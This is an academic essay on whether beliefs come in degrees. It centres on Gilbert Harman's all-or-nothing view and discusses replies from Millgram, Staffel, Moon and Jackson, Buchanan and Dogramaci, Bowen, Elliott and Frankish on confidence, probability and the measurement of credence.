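Even if degrees of belief were too hard to manage, concluding that rational people may do without them would require a further step, which Millgram calls the hardness rule. Under this rule, if a method of revising beliefs is too hard, it is rational to use the best of those that are easy enough. He argues that the rule is invalid because applying it everywhere would make whatever anyone does rational.

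His example is John, who has a mental block about mathematics, can't think clearly when he is hungry or flustered, and fails his final exam. Psychologists could in principle build a computational model of John that included these weaknesses. The model would be more accurate than one based on human abilities in general, and it would show that John could not have solved the problems. By the hardness rule, the exam was too hard for him, so the procedures that produced his wrong answers were rational. The same argument applies to any mistake, since a sufficiently detailed model could explain it in this way.

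If nobody could reason irrationally, it would make no sense to take a game theory class to reason better, and nobody could say that people are more rational than clams. There would also be no difference between how people reason and how they should, but Harman needs that difference to recommend one method over another.

Millgram allows that difficulty may sometimes matter. He compares the hardness rule to the principle that removing one hair from a head that isn't bald won't make it bald. That principle is safe to use a few times, but a person has to know when to stop. Harman's models already take account of limited human memory, so Harman needs a reason not to take account of John's hunger too.

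One natural place to stop is at the limits of what any human being can do. John failed at something that other people can do, but nobody can store 2^300 probabilities. This answer relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If no human being can follow a method, then nobody is rationally required to follow it.

Millgram grants that this sounds plausible but asks why the line should be drawn around a species. Psychologists have found errors that nearly everyone makes, and we don't want to call these rational just because they are common. If people lived among other species, some cleverer and some less so, human ability would not obviously be the standard for all of them. He also asks why "ought" should imply "can" for the species when it doesn't for John, who reasoned badly even though he could not pass his exam. If John knows that he can't think clearly, it may be pointless for him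 to try, but that doesn't make his muddled thinking rational.

Judgements of difficulty also vary with people's expectations. Millgram describes a high school senior whose teacher gives him a problem from a college textbook by mistake. He fails to solve it, and the teacher excuses him because it was too hard. Three months later, as a college freshman with the same abilities, he fails the same problem, and his new teacher tells him he should have worked harder or found a tutor. Millgram concludes that there is no single line between hard and too hard, and that anyone who argues from difficulty must say which interests determine where the line falls.

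Harman has a better answer about the full table than Millgram's examples suggest. John could have eaten breakfast and the freshman could have studied, but no amount of food, practice or tutoring would let anyone store 2^300 numbers, and a cleverer species couldn't do it either. The full table is therefore too hard by any standard, and Harman doesn't have to appeal to the limits of the human species. But the same argument equally excuses people from checking all their beliefs for consistency, and it does not show that keeping a few thousand probabilities in a network is too hard.

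The purpose of belief could also limit which norms apply to it. *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* argues that if people have outright beliefs to simplify their reasoning, then norms too complicated for people to follow cannot govern those beliefs, because following them would defeat the purpose. This supports Harman's modest rule about inconsistency but does not excuse John, whose confusion did not simplify his reasoning in any useful way. The argument does not extend to credences, which may serve a different purpose, such as accuracy.

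### Ideals, designers and facts

Someone can regard the probability rules as an ideal and accept that nobody can meet them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that young children can't run a mile in under four minutes, but they still aren't excellent runners. We can say they aren't excellent without blaming them or telling them to run faster. Similarly, a reflective adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency may be more rational than a young child who checks few, even though neither can check them all. "Ought implies can" limits what we may demand of people, but it less clearly limits the standards we use to compare them.

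There are reasons to be wary of such ideals. A being with unlimited memory would have all its conclusions at once, and it is doubtful whether it would reason at all. Approximating the ideal may also be the wrong goal for someone with limited time, since checking more beliefs for consistency leaves her less time to look for evidence. But Harman's position is closer to the idealist's than it first appears. Millgram quotes his remark that extensive use of probability is "too complicated for mere finite beings", and takes it to imply that other beings might do better to rely on probability.

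Millgram's last objection is that a designer can be rational to choose a shortcut without the reasoner that uses it being rational. An engineer who can't build an infinitely fast machine may sensibly choose a quick method that gives some wrong answers. Those answers are still errors, and nobody calls the machine rational for making them. People mostly don't choose whether to revise their beliefs by probabilities, and Harman himself allowed that reasoning may be largely automatic. If evolution gave them a method that takes little effort, that explains why they have it but doesn't show that they are rational to use it. People do choose some of their methods, as when someone decides whether to do long division or to write out the odds before buying a house. In those cases, as in the engineer's, the effort a method takes is a good reason for or against it.

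Harman's claim about what people do, unlike his claim about what rationality requires, doesn't depend on a hardness rule. If nobody can store a full table of probabilities, then nobody does, whatever rational people should aim for. The model of John that failed to show he was rational would still correctly predict that he fails the exam. The descriptive argument can fail only if its premises overstate what degrees of belief require or understate what people can do. The argument also applies to Harman's own theory. If people can't measure the coherence of everything they believe, they must revise their beliefs in response to something easier to detect, such as a contradiction they happen to notice or a fact they can't yet explain.

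## What makes one belief stronger than another if no number is stored?

The shopper is surer of her own name than of the corner shop's opening hours. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs have numbers attached can explain this by saying that the belief about her name has the higher number. Harman needed a different explanation, because he thought that people store only the beliefs and whatever connects them. Some later philosophers also do without graded belief, and explain confidence either as a belief about how likely something is or as a feeling.

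### Beliefs that are hard to give up

On page 22 of *Change in View*, in a passage that Staffel quotes, Harman guesses that the strength of a belief is "a kind of epiphenomenon", or side effect, of the rules by which people revise their beliefs. For example, a person may believe P more strongly than Q if she would find it harder to stop believing P, perhaps because she would have to change more of her view. Because Harman measured changes by counting beliefs, his guess gives fairly definite results in simple cases. If the shopper sees a notice saying that the shop has closed for the day, she can drop the belief that it is open and keep nearly all her other beliefs. To stop believing that her name is Anna, she would have to drop or reinterpret what she believes about her passport, her payslips and what her mother calls her. A rule that favours small changes will therefore lead her to keep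 the belief about her name, even though neither belief has a number attached to it.

The guess also applies to people who have never thought of their beliefs in terms of numbers. A young child with no idea of probability may find it harder to give up the belief that her father lives with her than the belief that there is jam in the cupboard.

But people can have some confidence in a claim they don't believe. Staffel takes an example from Keith Frankish's book *Mind and Supermind*, in which a woman watching a five-horse race is 0.5 confident that one horse, Darwin's Pride, will win. She believes neither that it will win nor that it won't. Harman therefore can't explain her confidence by how hard it would be to give up a belief, because she has none to give up.

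Harman could extend his guess to cover how easily a person would come to believe something. Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, mention a related proposal by Dominik Kauss, who explains a person's confidence in something by her tendency to believe it and how resilient that tendency is. A vague tip from a stable hand might convince the woman that Darwin's Pride will win, while the same tip about an outsider would leave her undecided. But a defender of this idea has to explain why the tip is enough for one horse and not the other, and the obvious explanation is that she was already more confident in Darwin's Pride.

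Staffel's own counterexample concerns a jar of red and black marbles in unknown proportions. You will draw two million marbles, putting each one back before the next draw, and you want to know whether the last will be black. In one case you have drawn 20, 19 of them black, and you are 0.95 confident. In the other you have drawn a million, 900,000 of them black, and you are 0.9 confident. In each case you then draw 20 red marbles in a row. If your confidence continues to match the share of black marbles, it falls to 19/40 = 0.475 in the first case but stays at about 0.9 (900,000/1,000,020) in the second. You would have to draw almost 895,000 red marbles in a row to bring the second down to 0.475. So the higher degree of confidence is much easier to overturn, whereas Harman's guess implies that it should be harder.

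Harman might object that he measured difficulty by how much a person's view would have to change, not by how much contrary evidence it would take to change it. But his measure gives the same result. After 20 draws, you can stop expecting a black marble just by supposing that the early draws were a fluke, whereas after a million you would have to believe that there had been an enormous coincidence or that somebody had tampered with the jar.

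Harman could reply more effectively that he was explaining a different kind of strength. Williamson warns that "degree of belief" can mean more than one thing, and Silva (2025), in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, distinguishes how convinced a person is from how confident she is. Moon's example of Fred, who clings to a prediction of rain without being especially sure of it, also separates firmness from confidence. If Harman's guess is only about firmness, the marbles support it. But then he still has to explain confidence, because *Change in view* lists being "quite confident something is not so" among the ways explicit belief is a matter of degree.

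### The argument from explicitness

Harman's account of strength also supports a separate argument against reasoning with degrees of belief, which Staffel calls the explicitness argument. According to this argument, people cannot reason with degrees of belief because only explicit attitudes can take part in reasoning and degrees of belief are always implicit. Staffel denies that they are always implicit, because Harman's only reason for thinking so is that strength depends on how a person's beliefs fit together, which the person need not represent. If the horse race and marbles examples refute that account, Harman loses this reason.

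Staffel adds that the argument would have a gap even if the account were right. A person can make an implicit belief explicit by inferring it, and Harman would have to show that she can't make the strength of a belief explicit in the same way. A person might imagine giving up each of two beliefs and notice which loss would force more changes to the rest of her view. But this would give her an all-or-nothing belief about how firmly she believes something. Harman could accept that she reasons from this belief and still deny that she reasons with a degree of belief.

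A similar question comes up about one of Staffel's examples of reasoning that seems to end in a degree of belief. Franz believes that Hinz, Kunz or Waltraud will soon become his boss, and that either Hinz or Kunz would promote him but Waltraud would not. From this he becomes 2/3 confident that he will be promoted. An opponent could say that Franz has concluded that the probability of a promotion is 2/3, which is an ordinary belief. Staffel asks us to suppose that Franz is 2/3 confident but has no settled opinion about the probability. This supposition clarifies her view, but it doesn't show that people like Franz lack the belief about probability.

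### Confidence as a belief about what is likely

Some philosophers think that Franz's confidence is just the belief about probability. *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities* gives a strict version of this view, on which being confident of something to degree n is believing that its probability is n. Someone who is 50% confident that the cafeteria will serve a certain dish believes that there is a 50% chance it will. The number is part of what she believes, and she either has that belief or lacks it.

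On this strict version, a person who has never considered a number seems to have no degrees of confidence. Moon and Jackson avoid this result by also counting beliefs with vaguer contents. If Fred believes that it will probably rain, he has a high degree of confidence that it will, and if he believes that it might rain, his confidence is above zero. They point out that even a young child can think that someone has probably gone shopping, may have stayed at home and is certainly not at the North Pole.

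Moon and Jackson also have to explain what sort of probability these beliefs are about. David Christensen raised the problem with the case of someone who is 0.4 confident that Jocko cheated on Friday's test. If she has a belief about her own degree of confidence, the explanation is circular. If she has a belief about how often people in some group cheat, her belief is about the group, although it seemed to be about Jocko. Moon and Jackson agree that neither interpretation works. They mean epistemic probability, which is roughly how well a person's knowledge or evidence supports something. Before doing the multiplication, Fred can truly say that 567 × 123 is unlikely to be 69,741, and afterwards that it very likely is. His evidence changed, even though the answer was the same all along.

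Moon and Jackson add that exact degrees of confidence are unusual. Someone who saw Jocko glance at his neighbour's paper would normally be only somewhat suspicious, and would think it somewhat likely that he cheated. She might be exactly 0.4 confident if all she knew was that he belonged to a group in which four people out of ten would cheat, but then she would also believe that there was a 0.4 chance that he cheated. Harman could welcome this, since only people who had done some arithmetic would have exact degrees of confidence.

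The vaguer beliefs also help with Staffel's objection that a person can be confident without knowing what probability to assign, because she can still believe that something might be so. But that belief reveals very little about how confident she is. The shopper may think that the shop is probably open and that it probably has milk, and be slightly more confident of the first. Moon and Jackson can account for the difference only if she believes that the shop is more likely to be open than to have milk. She would perhaps say so if asked, but until then this belief may be only implicit in Harman's sense.

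Putting likelihood in the content of a belief makes some complicated thoughts easier to understand. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) describes Amy, who is waiting for a package. She thinks it is 50% likely to have arrived if her mailman is at least twice as likely to have returned from vacation as the post office is to have lost it. This thought is hard to express by attaching one number to one proposition. If likelihood is part of what Amy believes, her thought is complicated in the same way as the sentence that expresses it.

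Incoherence also becomes a kind of inconsistency. If the shopper is 0.75 confident that the shop is open and 0.75 confident that it is closed, she has two beliefs that can't both be true, and under Harman's rule she should avoid this inconsistency once she notices it. Lennertz admits that this works only if the everyday notion of likelihood obeys the mathematical rules of probability, which somebody would have to show.

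### Whose evidence counts?

If confidence depends on evidence, two people with different evidence may seem unable to disagree. Suppose Lee has seen dark clouds and thinks rain is likely, while Max has read a reliable forecast and thinks it is unlikely. They seem to contradict each other, but if each belief is about that person's own evidence, both can be right.

Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, answer that the truth of Lee's belief depends on evidence, even though the belief is not about evidence. They borrow the distinction from John Perry. Two children in different time zones may both believe that it is noon, and only one may be right, though neither has ever thought about time zones. Following John MacFarlane, Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that anyone who assesses a claim about likelihood should judge it by her own evidence. So if Lee later reads the forecast,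 Lee should say that the earlier belief was false, even though it was reasonable at the time.

This also reduces what a person must understand to be confident of something. She needs the concept of chance or likelihood but not the concept of evidence, and Buchanan and Dogramaci think this requirement is about as demanding as it should be. So a shopper who has never considered a number can have degrees of confidence, but a dog that waits more eagerly at one door than at another cannot, unless it has some notion of likelihood. People who think the dog is more confident about one door will see this as a reason to reject the view.

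Buchanan and Dogramaci also explain conditionalization in a way that makes it look like all-or-nothing reasoning. On their view, the shopper's degree of confidence that the shop is open given that the lights are on is a belief she holds under the supposition that they are on. It amounts to believing that if the lights are on, the shop is 0.95 likely to be open. When she sees that the lights are on, she concludes that the shop is 0.95 likely to be open, using the ordinary rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q".

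Other ordinary rules fail for such beliefs, however. Suppose Arshile has two children, at least one of whom is a girl, and that boys and girls are equally likely. The chance that both are girls is 1/3, because three possibilities are equally likely (two girls, an older girl with a younger boy, and an older boy with a younger girl). But if the older child is a girl, the chance that both are girls is 1/2, and the same is true if the younger is. Since at least one of these is true, reasoning by cases gives the wrong answer, 1/2. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that reasoning by cases is unsafe here, and argue that any theory has to allow for this. They may be right, but it means people can't reason about probabilities just as they reason about everything else.

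### Confidence without a matching belief

Jackson (2022), in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, argues that someone can be confident to some degree without having a belief about likelihood, which would be impossible if confidence were such a belief. She and Moon had earlier defended the view that it is, though she does not accept it herself. In her example, Sally tells her mother about a quarrel between two friends, saying that Billy said Erica had said she knew he believed she was angry with him. Sally's mother can only just follow this. She knows that Sally tends to take Billy's side, so she is only moderately confident that it is true. To believe that it is moderately likely, she would have to grasp a slightly more complicated proposition, which she cannot do.

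Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that we normally say such a person thinks there is a fair chance that it is true, so Jackson has assumed what she needs to prove. Others may doubt that there is a sharp line between what a person can and can't grasp. Jackson admits that Sally's mother might still grasp a thought after a "not" is added to it, but Jackson needs only one possible case in which adding "probably" makes a thought too hard to grasp. The example seems possible, though unusual. If it works, confidence is not always a belief about likelihood, but Harman could still explain most everyday confidence that way.

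Lennertz discusses a more common objection, which he calls the Inscrutable Evidence Argument. He develops a case by Jason Konek, in which Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. In Lennertz's version, the claim is that the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. Amy knows that a prime of this size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and she knows how to multiply and subtract, so her evidence determines the answer. (Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in rotation, which is enough to show that this prime ends in 1.) But she hasn't done the calculation, and she is 0.5 confident that the package has arrived. She doesn't believe that her evidence makes its arrival 0.5 likely, because she knows that the correct likelihood is either 0 or 1.

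Moon and Jackson would say that Amy is thinking of two kinds of probability, and that the epistemic probability really is 0.5. Lennertz instead says she accepts that the package is 0.5 likely to have arrived, without believing it. He takes this notion of acceptance from Michael Bratman. A person accepts something when she relies on it for a particular purpose, whether or not she thinks it is true. You can use Newton's laws to predict where a water balloon will land even if you think Einstein's are correct. Lennertz also describes Zelda, who is dividing a restaurant tip among five people. She works out the tip several times by her own complicated rules, and her answer alternates between $45 and $55. Her parking meter is running out, so she accepts that the tip is $50 and asks everyone for $10, though she believes the right total is either $45 or $55.

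Lennertz leaves it open whether Amy's acceptance counts as a degree of confidence. If it does, some degrees of confidence are not beliefs, and if it doesn't, Amy only acts as though she were 0.5 confident. Either way, he should explain why she accepts 0.5 and not some other number. If he says that she is equally confident in each of the four digits, he has used confidence to explain acceptance. He could say instead that she counts two favourable digits out of four, which requires only ordinary beliefs. That works for Amy, but not for a mathematician who has a strong hunch about an unproved theorem and no alternatives to count.

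Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, objects to the link with evidence itself. Rudolf Carnap thought that a person's confidence should ideally match what her evidence supports, while Ramsey, de Finetti and others disagreed. Schwarz argues that both sides understood confidence in a way that left this question open. Someone might bet heavily on a horse and say she is confident it will win, while judging that the evidence is against it. She may be irrational, but the description makes sense. Buchanan and Dogramaci can answer that she believes the horse is likely to win without believing that it is likely *on her evidence*. Schwarz thinks this defence works only if they stop defining likelihood by evidence. But then it is unclear what believing that the horse is likely to win consists in. It isn't a belief that the world is a certain way, and perhaps we can explain it only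 as confidence that the horse will win.

Schwarz has two further objections. The first is that decision theory uses only a person's degrees of confidence and her preferences, so if her degrees of confidence are beliefs about likelihood, all her other beliefs play no part in her decisions. The second is that the numbers measure how confident a person is in one thing compared with another, much as numbers can measure how much more she wants one thing than another. The first objection should not worry Harman. He thought that people mostly act on ordinary beliefs and use probabilities only in special cases, so he would not expect beliefs about likelihood to play the part that decision theorists give to degrees of confidence.

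### Would this rescue Harman?

If Harman adopted this view, he could answer the counterexamples to his account of strength. The woman at the races does have an all-or-nothing belief, that Darwin's Pride is 0.5 likely to win. In the marbles example, after 20 draws you believe that the last marble is 0.95 likely to be black, but you would easily give up this belief. After a million draws you believe that it is 0.9 likely to be black, and you would not easily give up that belief. The probability is part of what you believe, and Harman's guess can explain how firmly you believe it. Such beliefs can also be explicit, so people can reason with them.

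The view would fit less well with Harman's rule of minimal change. If the locked door lowers the shopper's confidence in forty propositions by a few hundredths each, and each degree of confidence is a separate belief with an exact number, she must drop forty beliefs and add forty others. Harman's rule would discourage this, even though every change is tiny. Beliefs that something is merely probable would mostly survive, so the rule favours vague beliefs over exact ones.

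Harman's argument from memory is also unaffected. Storing 2,047 beliefs about the probabilities of combinations takes at least as much room as storing 2,047 numbers. Turning conditionalization into an ordinary inference doesn't help much either. Suppose the shopper believes that if the lights are on, the shop is 0.95 likely to be open. Then she sees that the lights are on, but also sees a notice saying "closed". She should not conclude that the shop is 0.95 likely to be open, so the notice must change her belief about what the lights indicate. To prepare for such cases, she would again need a separate entry for every combination of evidence, unless she can work out what to believe when she sees the evidence.

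So Harman could keep his claim that belief is all-or-nothing, but it would no longer count against his opponents. Buchanan and Dogramaci agree that belief has no degrees, but they think Bayesian theories of decision and evidence describe a real state of mind. They think the numbers in those theories are part of what people believe.

### Confidence as a feeling

*Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences (2025)* gives another account in which belief itself has no degrees. ("Doxastic" means having to do with belief.) The paper defines confidence as a metacognitive feeling, a feeling about one's own thinking, such as the sense of having a name on the tip of one's tongue. Feelings can be stronger or weaker, and people can also have beliefs about probabilities. According to the paper, this is enough to explain why belief seems to come in degrees, without a further attitude that has degrees itself.

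This account fits someone who has never thought of her beliefs in numbers. When the shopper asks herself what her name is and then when the shop closes, she may feel surer of one answer than the other without thinking about likelihood. A small child could do the same. The shopper also wouldn't have to store the feeling, since it could arise only when she considers the question.

But even when she is asleep or thinking about something else, she is surer of her name than of the shop's hours. A defender could say that she would feel surer of her name if she considered both. Something in her must then make that feeling stronger. It could be how quickly the answer comes to mind, how many other beliefs support it (as Harman might suggest), or a stored degree of belief. We can't tell which from the feeling alone.

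Feelings can also fail to match the way people act. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey pointed out that people often feel almost nothing about what they believe most strongly, because they take it for granted. The shopper has no feeling of certainty about her own name, though she would bet a great deal on it. The reverse also happens. Someone who has checked twice that she turned off the stove may still feel unsure, but would give long odds that it is off. A defender can say that she has a weak feeling of confidence but also believes the stove is very probably off, and that this belief explains her bet. Her belief about probability then fills most of the role philosophers wanted degrees of confidence to fill. If she has never formed such a belief, only her feeling is left to explain her bet, and feeling unsure would not lead her to give long odds.

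## Can someone have a degree of belief without a number in mind?

A shopper who has checked her stove twice may give long odds that it is off without having thought of a number. Most defenders of degrees of belief see no problem with this. A bag of flour has a mass of one kilogram although there is no number in the flour, and the same mass is a different number in pounds. Similarly, a theorist may use 0.99 to measure how confident the shopper is, though her confidence is not itself a number. The most common reply to Harman is therefore to grant that people don't store numbers but deny that degrees of belief require them to.

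The idea that belief is comparative first, and numerical only as a matter of measurement, is older than Harman's objection. Dubois (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bernard Koopman and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Elliott (2020), in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, quotes Koopman's view that the number is a mathematical construct that theorists derive from comparisons under special conditions. Schwarz adds that the scale from 0 to 1 is a convention. We could use 0 to 100, or the negative logarithms of probabilities. On one logarithmic scale, heads on one toss of a fair coin gets 1 and three heads in a row gets 3, because we add the numbers for independent events instead of multiplying them as we do with probabilities.

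### From comparisons to numbers

Measuring mass with a pan balance requires knowing only which of two loads is heavier and what happens when loads share a pan. If a bag of flour balances ten identical weights, it has ten times the mass of one of them. Being more confident of A than of B is like A's pan sinking, and joining mutually exclusive alternatives with "or" is like putting loads in the same pan.

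Only some sets of comparisons can yield probabilities. The usual conditions are these:

- Of any two propositions, the person is either more confident of one or equally confident of both.
- If she is at least as confident of A as of B, and of B as of C, she is at least as confident of A as of C.
- She is more confident of what is certain than of what is impossible, and at least as confident of anything else as of the impossible.
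- If C excludes both A and B, she is at least as confident of "A or C" as of "B or C" exactly when she is at least as confident of A as of B.

Adding C to both sides is like adding equal weights to both pans, which doesn't change which side is heavier. Together with the other conditions, this one implies that nobody is more confident of a proposition than of something it entails, which *Comparative Uncertainty, Belief Functions and Accepted Beliefs* (2013) lists as a separate condition. For example, "rain" is equivalent to "rain with wind, or rain without wind", so the shopper can't be more confident of rain with wind than of rain.

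Now suppose the shopper is wondering whether it will rain tomorrow. A friend shows her a row of 100 urns, each with 100 balls. The first urn has one red ball, the second has two, and so on up to the last, which has 100. Someone will draw one ball from an urn without looking, and the shopper is equally confident of each ball being drawn. Numbers that match her comparisons and add up to 1 must give each ball in that urn 0.01. Drawing a red ball therefore gets 0.30 if the urn has 30 red balls and 0.40 if it has 40.

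The friend then asks, for various urns, whether she is more confident of rain or of drawing red. With 30 red balls she is more confident of rain, and with 40 she is more confident of red. Her degree of belief in rain therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.40, and her degree of belief that it won't rain lies between 0.60 and 0.70. She hasn't mentioned a number, and her friend got these numbers by counting balls. If she has an answer for every urn, at most four more questions will show that her confidence in rain either matches her confidence in drawing red from one urn or falls between two urns that differ by one red ball. With urns of 10,000 balls, he could measure her confidence more finely.

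The urns also solve a mathematical problem. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that a ranking can meet all four conditions although no probabilities fit it. Suppose five horses are racing, Aristotle, Bacon, Confucius, Descartes and Epicurus, and a spectator makes these comparisons about which will win:

| More confident of | Than of |
|---|---|
| Aristotle or Confucius | Descartes |
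| Aristotle or Descartes | Bacon or Confucius |
| Confucius or Descartes | Aristotle or Epicurus |
| Bacon or Epicurus | Aristotle, Confucius or Descartes |

No probabilities fit these comparisons. Those in the left column would need a larger total than those in the right, but each column contains Aristotle, Confucius and Descartes twice and Bacon and Epicurus once, so the totals are equal. Such comparisons can't arise if, whenever she is more confident of one thing than another, she can also find an urn that falls between them.

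Nobody has made that many comparisons, but a defender can answer that measuring confidence precisely may require more than having it, just as flour has mass even in a kitchen without scales. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) makes a similar point about an axiom in its own proof. It is not very plausible that comparative probability exists only if the axiom holds, but much more plausible that measuring it requires the axiom.

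### When the comparisons run out

When the friend reaches the urn with 35 red balls, the shopper may have no answer. She is not necessarily equally confident of rain and red. If she were, one more red ball should make her more confident of red than of rain, but she may be just as undecided about the urn with 36. In that case, her comparisons fix only a range for her degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks why someone's degree of belief about global warming should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, allows that a cook may be at least 0.6 and at most 0.9 confident that his stew will turn out well, with no exact figure in between.

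Without the urns, even a complete ranking can leave a wide range of possible probabilities. Suppose the shopper thinks that tomorrow will be exactly one of dry, rainy or snowy. She is more confident that it will be dry than that it will rain or snow, and more confident of rain than of snow, which she thinks is possible. These comparisons settle the order of all eight propositions she can build from the three, including the certain one and the impossible one. Probabilities of 0.6 for dry, 0.3 for rain and 0.1 for snow fit the ranking, but so do 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. In the first case she is three times as confident of rain as of snow, and in the second only one and a half times. Her degree of belief that it will be dry could be anything between 0.5 and 1.

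Elliott raises this difficulty for comparativism, the view that degrees of belief reduce to comparisons of confidence. People seem to mean something when they say they are twice as confident of one thing as of another, and he doubts that comparisons can capture what they mean. He also doubts that comparisons can distinguish enough states of mind. Two people might rank tomorrow's possible weather in the same order of likelihood, even though one would pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if tomorrow is dry and the other up to 90p.

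A comparativist can answer that these two people would match dry weather with different urns, so their full rankings differ. She can also use the urns to explain "twice as confident". If rain matches the urn with 40 red balls and snow the urn with 20, the shopper is twice as confident of rain, because 40 balls make up two sets of 20. This is a good answer for someone whose ranking includes the urns, at least implicitly. If someone ranks only the weather, the comparativist has to say that there is no fact about how many times more confident that person is of one kind of weather than another.

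Miriam Bowen, who defends comparativism, accepts much of this. According to Bowen (2020), comparativists have reason to use ranges both because of the question about ratios and because of the question of how to compare one person's confidence with another's. Bowen (2021) represents a person by a set of probability functions instead of one. If the shopper has no view on whether rain is more likely than drawing a red ball from the urn with 35 red balls, some functions in the set make rain more likely and others make it less likely. Someone who suspends judgement about rain might have a range from 0.2 to 0.7 for rain and so from 0.3 to 0.8 for no rain, with both ranges extending well to either side of one half. Elliott explains in *How to Read a Representor* that, on this reading of the set, the person's opinions are the comparisons on which all the functions agree. He thinks the reading has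 important limitations and proposes a different one.

People also make comparisons that no probabilities fit. The shopper might be more confident that the shop is shut because the owner is ill than that it is shut at all, whereas a bag of flour is never lighter than half its contents. Elliott (2020), in *'Ramseyfying' Probabilistic Comparativism*, calls the coherence conditions that comparativists usually use unrealistically strong, and develops a suggestion of Ramsey's that might allow weaker ones. Such an inconsistency may often leave other comparisons unaffected, since the shopper's confused judgement about the owner's illness need not change how she compares rain with the urns. But a defender who wants to measure all her confidence on one scale must assume she is far more consistent than most people.

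### What do the numbers measure?

De Finetti once proposed to define a person's degree of belief by her bets. If she thinks 35p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, her degree of belief in rain is 0.35. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek criticise this definition in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), along with later accounts that rely on preferences more generally. Someone who disapproves of gambling may refuse every ticket, however confident she is. An offer to bet can also change a person's opinion, since a stranger who offers generous odds may know something she doesn't.

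Eriksson and Hájek describe a Buddhist monk who has no preferences. He can still be more confident that the sun will rise than that it will rain, although he would choose no bet. If such a monk is possible, degrees of belief can't consist in a person's choices, though her choices can be evidence of them. A philosopher who thinks that preferences are part of having a mind will reject the example, but the gambler's refusal is harder to dismiss because people like her exist.

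Eriksson and Hájek conclude that "degree of belief" should be a primitive concept, one that a theory uses without defining it in other terms. We understand it through its role in a theory of rational belief and decision. This protects the measurement reply from the objection that nobody can define what the numbers measure. But it doesn't answer Harman's question about what is in the mind, because a primitive concept can apply to something with a complicated inner structure. People spoke of heat, for example, long before anyone explained it by the motion of molecules.

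Bowen (2023), in *Comparative Beliefs and Imprecise Credences*, begins from Eriksson and Hájek's criticisms but takes comparisons of confidence as primitive. She writes that we don't literally have "little numbers attached to our beliefs" and finds comparisons more psychologically plausible. She also points out that it is natural to say that someone lacks a comparison. Stefánsson (2016) agrees that comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical ones are not. He concludes that the basic norm of rationality here requires comparisons, not numbers, to meet certain constraints.

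Bowen defends the view most fully in *What Are Degrees of Belief? A Defence of Comparativism* (*Synthese*, 2026), which Schwarz recommends. As Schwarz summarises it, the paper takes the relation "more confident than" as given, and a single probability function represents that relation if it meets certain formal constraints. Schwarz thinks a complete account must also explain what being more confident means, and that the explanation will eventually involve dispositions to act. Without some such explanation, it is hard to tell whether a shopper who has never compared rain with a draw from an urn is already more confident of one, or would become so only when asked.

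### Frankish's two levels

In *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief*, Keith Frankish (2009) observes that we explain people's actions sometimes by how confident they are and sometimes by what they simply believe, and he asks how both kinds of belief could guide rational action. He had already answered in *Mind and Supermind* that the two kinds belong to different levels of the mind.

According to the review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankish's "basic mind" is non-conscious, and its beliefs come in degrees, form passively and don't involve language. He understands these graded beliefs as dispositions. The shopper is 0.35 confident of rain if she tends to choose and act as someone with that degree of belief would, whether or not anything in her head has the value 0.35. The "supermind" is conscious, and its beliefs are all-or-nothing. She believes outright that the shop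 is open when she commits to using that as a premise. A lawyer who accepts in court that his client is innocent makes a similar commitment, but he may not believe it. Outright belief differs in that the person uses it in her reasoning generally and is highly confident of it.

The levels are connected, since facts about a person's basic mind make it true that she has a supermind. When the shopper reasons from "the shop is open" to "I can buy milk", her conclusion leads her to go out because she is disposed to stand by her premises. Frankish can also easily explain how a woman can be half confident that a racehorse will win without believing that it will, since she has the dispositions but hasn't made the commitment.

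Harman could accept much of this, because people's conscious premises are all-or-nothing and the degrees describe how they tend to behave. But he allowed that explicit beliefs can be unconscious, and so does the reviewer, who sees no reason to confine outright belief to the conscious mind. The reviewer also denies that degrees of confidence are always hidden from us. A person can feel her confidence fall as she hears evidence against her view, and rise again as she thinks of a rebuttal. This seems right, and it suggests that the distinction between graded and outright belief doesn't match the one between unconscious and conscious belief.

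Frankish's outright beliefs also bring back the preface paradox, because an author can be highly confident of each claim in her book but not of all of them together. He replies that we have to live with the tension. The reviewer asks why he doesn't then keep only graded belief. Frankish could answer that treating questions as settled is useful, but he would still need to explain how commitments arise from dispositions, and the reviewer finds no such explanation in the book.

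### Can a person reason from a disposition?

Suppose the shopper has visited the shop on ten Sundays and found it open on nine. She would pay up to 90p for a ticket worth £1 if it is open this Sunday, and if asked to match its being open with an urn, she would pick the one with 90 red balls. A theorist can fairly say that her degree of belief is 0.9. But she reasoned from an ordinary belief about her ten visits. The figure summarises what she would do, and she may have no further state of confidence that helped produce her choices.

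Harman could reply that he was asking what people reason from. *Change in view* describes principles of reasoning as principles for modifying representations in memory, so they can't apply to a disposition that isn't represented anywhere. A falling stone follows an equation without calculating anything, and a person's choices could likewise fit the probability rules even if probabilities played no part in her reasoning.

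One answer is that the relevant dispositions include dispositions to reason. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* discusses someone who believes that there is beer in his fridge. He is disposed to offer a guest a beer, to feel surprise if the fridge is empty, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Someone less confident might check before making the offer and be less surprised to find none. On this approach, drawing conclusions is part of believing, whether the belief is outright or graded. This poses some difficulty for Harman, because if all beliefs are dispositions of this kind, so are the all-or-nothing beliefs he appeals to.

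But we can know which conclusions a person is disposed to draw without knowing what leads her to draw them. Harman wanted explicit beliefs to be causes, so a defender of degrees of belief does better to say that the dispositions have a cause that itself comes in degrees.

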